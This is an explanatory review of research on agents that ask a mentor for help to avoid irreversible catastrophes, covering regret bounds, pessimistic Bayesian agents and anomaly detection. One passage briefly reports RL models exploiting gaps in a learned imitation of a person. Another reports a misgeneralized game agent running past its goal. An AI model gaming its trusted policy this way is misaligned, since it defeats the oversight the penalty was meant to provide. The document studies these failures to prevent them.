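*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can keep its total risk of catastrophe small by asking a mentor for help, while needing the mentor less and less. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a crashed vehicle.

At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take, and the agent takes it. The agent gets no other feedback, so it never learns how risky an action was. This matches reality, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

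Let μ_t be one minus the hazard, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step t if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the success rate of the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, with both facing the same situations. If the mentor would get through the run safely 99% of the time and the agent 97% of the time, the regret is two percentage points.

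### Why a falling error rate is not enough

Learning theory usually counts an algorithm as successful if its average loss per step tends to zero. The total loss may still grow without limit. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe at step t is 1/(t+1), so that it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. The probability of surviving T steps is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1),

which tends to zero. If the risk is 1/(t+1)² instead, most factors cancel in the same way and leave (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which never falls below one half.

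| Steps | Average risk per step, 1/(t+1) | Survival | Average risk per step, 1/(t+1)² | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.1% | 0.064% | 50.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.00006% | 50.0% |

The average risk tends to zero in both cases, but only the risks of 1/(t+1)² have a finite sum, about 0.64. If no single step is certain to fail, the probability of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

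Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as the planned run gets longer. An agent can't later reduce the risk it has already run, but one that will work for a million steps can be stricter from the start than one that will work for a thousand.

### When an agent has to guess

Without further restrictions, no algorithm can both keep the total risk small and have the share of steps on which it asks the mentor tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks this rarely, there are environments in which the mentor never fails but the agent's probability of a catastrophe tends to 100%.

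In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle, where L limits how fast risk can change from one situation to another. A separate coin flip for each section decides which action is safe, so advice about one section is useless in the others.

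Suppose a run has a million steps, the agent asks 10,000 times, L is 1 and there are 20,000 sections. At least half of the sections never receive any advice. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 250,000 wrong actions. Their average risk is 1 in 80,000, but the risks add up to 3.1, and the agent has about a 4% chance of surviving the run. If it asked half as often and there were half as many sections, the sum would double and the chance of survival would drop to 0.2%.

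The number of sections has to lie between the number of requests and the number of steps. With few sections, the agent can ask about every one. With a million sections, wrong actions do so little harm that even an agent that always chose wrongly would survive at least 61% of the time.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The positive result rests on two conditions. One is that advice carries over to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then taking the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most

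L × (distance between x and x′).

This condition is not enough by itself, because the impossible environment above also satisfies it. The mentor must also follow a fixed rule that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent knows a class of candidate rules that includes the mentor's, and this class must not be too rich. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. For rules of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than c", the dimension is 1, because no value of c leads to operating on the smaller of two tumours but not the larger. In the impossible environment, the mentor's rule can switch at every boundary between sections, and the number of sections grows with the length of the run, so no finite dimension is enough for runs of every length.

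A finite VC dimension is enough if no region of situations comes up more than 1/σ times as often as it would under a uniform distribution. If an opponent can pick every situation, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. For the tumour rules, this number is infinite if size is continuous, because the opponent can keep choosing sizes inside the range that is still undecided.

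The algorithm combines a learner with a check. The learner, a version of a standard method called Hedge, gives every candidate rule a weight and lowers the weights of rules that don't match the mentor's answers. It picks a rule at random, favoring those with higher weights, and proposes that rule's action. To keep learning, it also asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps. The check takes the past requests in which the mentor chose the proposed action and finds the situation most similar to the current one. If that situation is still too different, the agent asks the mentor.

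The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be, because the agent only takes actions that the mentor took in a similar situation. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a run of T steps are:

- number of mistakes: T^(1/(2n+1))
- extra risk per mistake: T^(−2/(2n+1))
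- total extra risk: T^(−1/(2n+1))
- requests for help: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With one dimension and a million steps, the agent makes 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the total extra risk is 1%. It asks the mentor 100,000 times, or at 10% of steps. Over a billion steps, it makes 1,000 mistakes, but each adds a risk of only one in a million, so the total extra risk falls to 0.1%. The agent then asks at about 3% of steps.

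The agent has to know T to set its thresholds. If it doesn't know T, it can plan for a million steps, then two million, then four million, and so on. In one dimension, each stretch carries about 79% of the risk of the one before, so the total stays bounded. If the first stretch has an extra risk of 1%, the total is at most about 4.8%, however long the agent works. But the total no longer tends to zero, because the risk from the first stretch remains.

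The local generalization assumption excludes environments where a tiny difference between situations can mean disaster instead of safety. Suppose any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, and the mentor chooses differently in one of 100,000 small sections. An agent that asks 10,000 times in a million steps has at most about a 10% chance of asking about that section, and otherwise it almost certainly fails, even though the mentor's rule is very simple, with a VC dimension of 2. Software agents often face such cases. For example, a one-character difference can determine whether a command deletes a temporary folder or the whole project. The assumption can still hold if the agent measures distance in a way that puts these two commands far apart.

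### When actions change later situations

Comparing the agent with the mentor in the same situations can hide the harm done by an earlier mistake. Suppose the agent must choose at the first step between a door to "Heaven", where every later step brings a high reward, and a door to "Hell", where every later step brings a low one. If it chooses Hell, all later actions are equally bad, so it looks perfect from then on compared with a mentor who is also in Hell.

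Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues close this gap in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. There may be infinitely many states, some changes may be irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Two earlier guarantees for agents with outside help, both from 2019, cover only environments with finitely many states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

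Local generalization now concerns the next state. If the agent takes the mentor's action from a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance. So each mistake has at most that probability of diverting the run from the course it would have taken under the mentor. If D is the sum of these probabilities over all expected mistakes, the chance that the run is ever diverted is at most D. Each step is worth at most 1, so a diverted run can lose at most T in reward, and the expected loss is at most about T × D.

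The factor T also appears in behaviour cloning, but here D shrinks as the planned run gets longer. The loss therefore grows more slowly than T, and the average reward per step approaches the mentor's. Unlike DAgger, the agent does not need an expert's label for every situation. By the same argument, the agent's probability of an absorbing failure can exceed the mentor's by at most D, which limits the run failure rate.

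The proof also works for learners other than Hedge. Any algorithm that makes few mistakes when mistakes are harmless can propose the actions, as long as the agent asks the mentor whenever the proposal is unfamiliar.

### How many requests a realistic run would need

In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor and the extra risk of a catastrophe both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the run length, apart from constants and logarithms. The next table shows this factor and the run length at which it reaches 1%.

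| Dimensions n | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the factor is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 73% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With ten dimensions, an agent following these rates would ask for advice at nearly three quarters of the steps in a 1,000-step run. It asks this often because it must have advice near every situation it may meet. Halving the permitted distance between a situation and the nearest advice doubles the number of requests needed to cover a line, quadruples it for a square, and multiplies it by about 1,000 in ten dimensions. Language models typically represent a text with thousands of numbers, although the situations in a particular job may vary in far fewer ways.

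The table omits factors that make the bound on extra risk larger, namely L and the dimension of the rule class times the logarithm of T. For a million steps, that logarithm is 13.8, so even with a single dimension and every other constant equal to 1, the bound would be about 44% instead of 3.2%. These are upper limits, and a real agent might do much better, but an operator could not rely on that.

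Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They cite the number of requests, the amount of computation a large class of rules requires, and the assumptions that the agent observes the full state and knows which class contains the mentor's rule. They expect the algorithm to improve greatly if the agent starts with recorded mentor decisions, because it would not have to cover the whole space by asking. KnowNo's conformal threshold relies on such recordings, but it stays fixed, so the robot does not learn to ask less.

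### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to ask by considering what the world might be like, without measuring similarity. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that starts with a possibly infinite list of world models. Each model predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

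To choose an action, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the lowest expected reward for each plan under any of these models, and follows the plan for which this value is highest. If it has selected 20 models and one predicts disaster from an action, the agent avoids that action, even if the other 19 predict a large reward.

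Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their current weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking tends to zero.

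Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the current action, within certain limits on time and memory. Let w be the prior weight of one particular model, which matches the real world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Then, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

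the following is true at all times: if E has not happened yet, the agent does not make it happen, unless the mentor chose the action.

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it does not weaken as the run gets longer. It also covers events that the designers never thought of or could not describe. But it applies to one event at a time: for any given event, some β makes the risk as small as desired, but no single β does so for all events, because w can be arbitrarily small. To cover several events together, an operator would have to add up their risks.

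The proof uses the doomsday model with weight w. Until E happens, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. By Ville's inequality, the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same holds for the doomsday model. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model stays among those the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

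The theorem requires the true world to be on the list with a positive weight, which may be tiny. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which can make the agent nearly certain of the true model but does not change the ratio between the weights of the true model and the doomsday model. Suppose each extra bit needed to write down a model halves its prior weight, and describing E takes 20 extra bits. The doomsday model then has about a millionth of the true model's weight. Even if the agent is almost certain of the true model, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of about 99.999999%.

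Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem. It would have to test a vast or infinite number of world models against its entire history and find the best plan for the whole future against the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only for very simple classes of models. They show that requests to the mentor eventually become rare, but they give no limit on the number of requests in a run of a given length. With β so close to 1, the agent has to consider so many bleak models that it would presumably ask almost constantly for a long time.

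A pessimistic agent can still act differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise a model for straying from a trusted policy. If the trusted policy is a learned imitation of a person, it may give some probability to actions the person would never take, and the trained model can exploit them. The paper proposes an imitator that avoids anything the person might never do and asks for help when in doubt. It acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

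### When the mentor is wrong

In both papers, Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does almost as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.001% risk of a catastrophe at each step, almost every run of a million steps will include one, and an agent with no regret would do just as badly. In the 2024 paper, they argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the application.

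The theory allows a mentor to follow an imperfect rule but not to make random mistakes. The algorithm would treat a tired doctor's wrong answer as valid advice for every similar patient, so the agent could repeat one mistake many times.

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor may act randomly. The theorem does not cover the mentor's actions, so the operator has to add their risk to the total, and this risk grows with every request. Once E has happened, it is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. However, the mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never produce it themselves.

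An agent could also learn to correct its expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that pay for an expert's answer and then decide how to respond to it. The bound on their total excess loss has separate terms for the risk of acting without the expert, the risk of acting after a request, and learning how to respond. This bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The average excess loss per round therefore tends to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing, so it does not rule out an absorbing failure in a long run.

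### When no mentor is available

Supplying mentors gets harder as the number of agents grows. If 10,000 agents each take 1,000 steps a day and ask for help at 1% of them, people must answer 100,000 requests a day. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero reward. Acting can earn a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change only gradually with distance from it.

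They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts at the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Caution is not enough if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then cannot safely find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm does well. Their own algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where results show that acting does harm. Its average regret tends to zero when situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Total regret may still grow, so this guarantee is weaker than the one Plaut and colleagues give for an agent with a mentor, and the bound again gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions increases.

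The agent must also be able to do nothing safely. A program that sorts email can leave a message unsorted, but a self-driving car on a motorway has to keep steering.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The algorithms that use a mentor assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well an agent recognises unfamiliar situations in a simple video game. In training, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, to choose its next action.

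The researchers first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 test levels, and help improved the results with all five. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of the level, the one thing that had changed since training.

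They then used an anomaly detector, a model that measures how much an observation differs from those seen in training. It worked better than the agent's uncertainty, especially when given the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the uncertainty measures, probably because random requests also come early in a level.

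The researchers got a much better rule for asking by training it on the test levels themselves, which a real operator could not do. It beat every other method. The version given the raw image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The version given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably contained no information about the coin, because during training the agent could succeed by always running to the right. If so, two levels with the coin in different places would have almost identical representations, and an agent that measured distance between representations would have no reason to ask.
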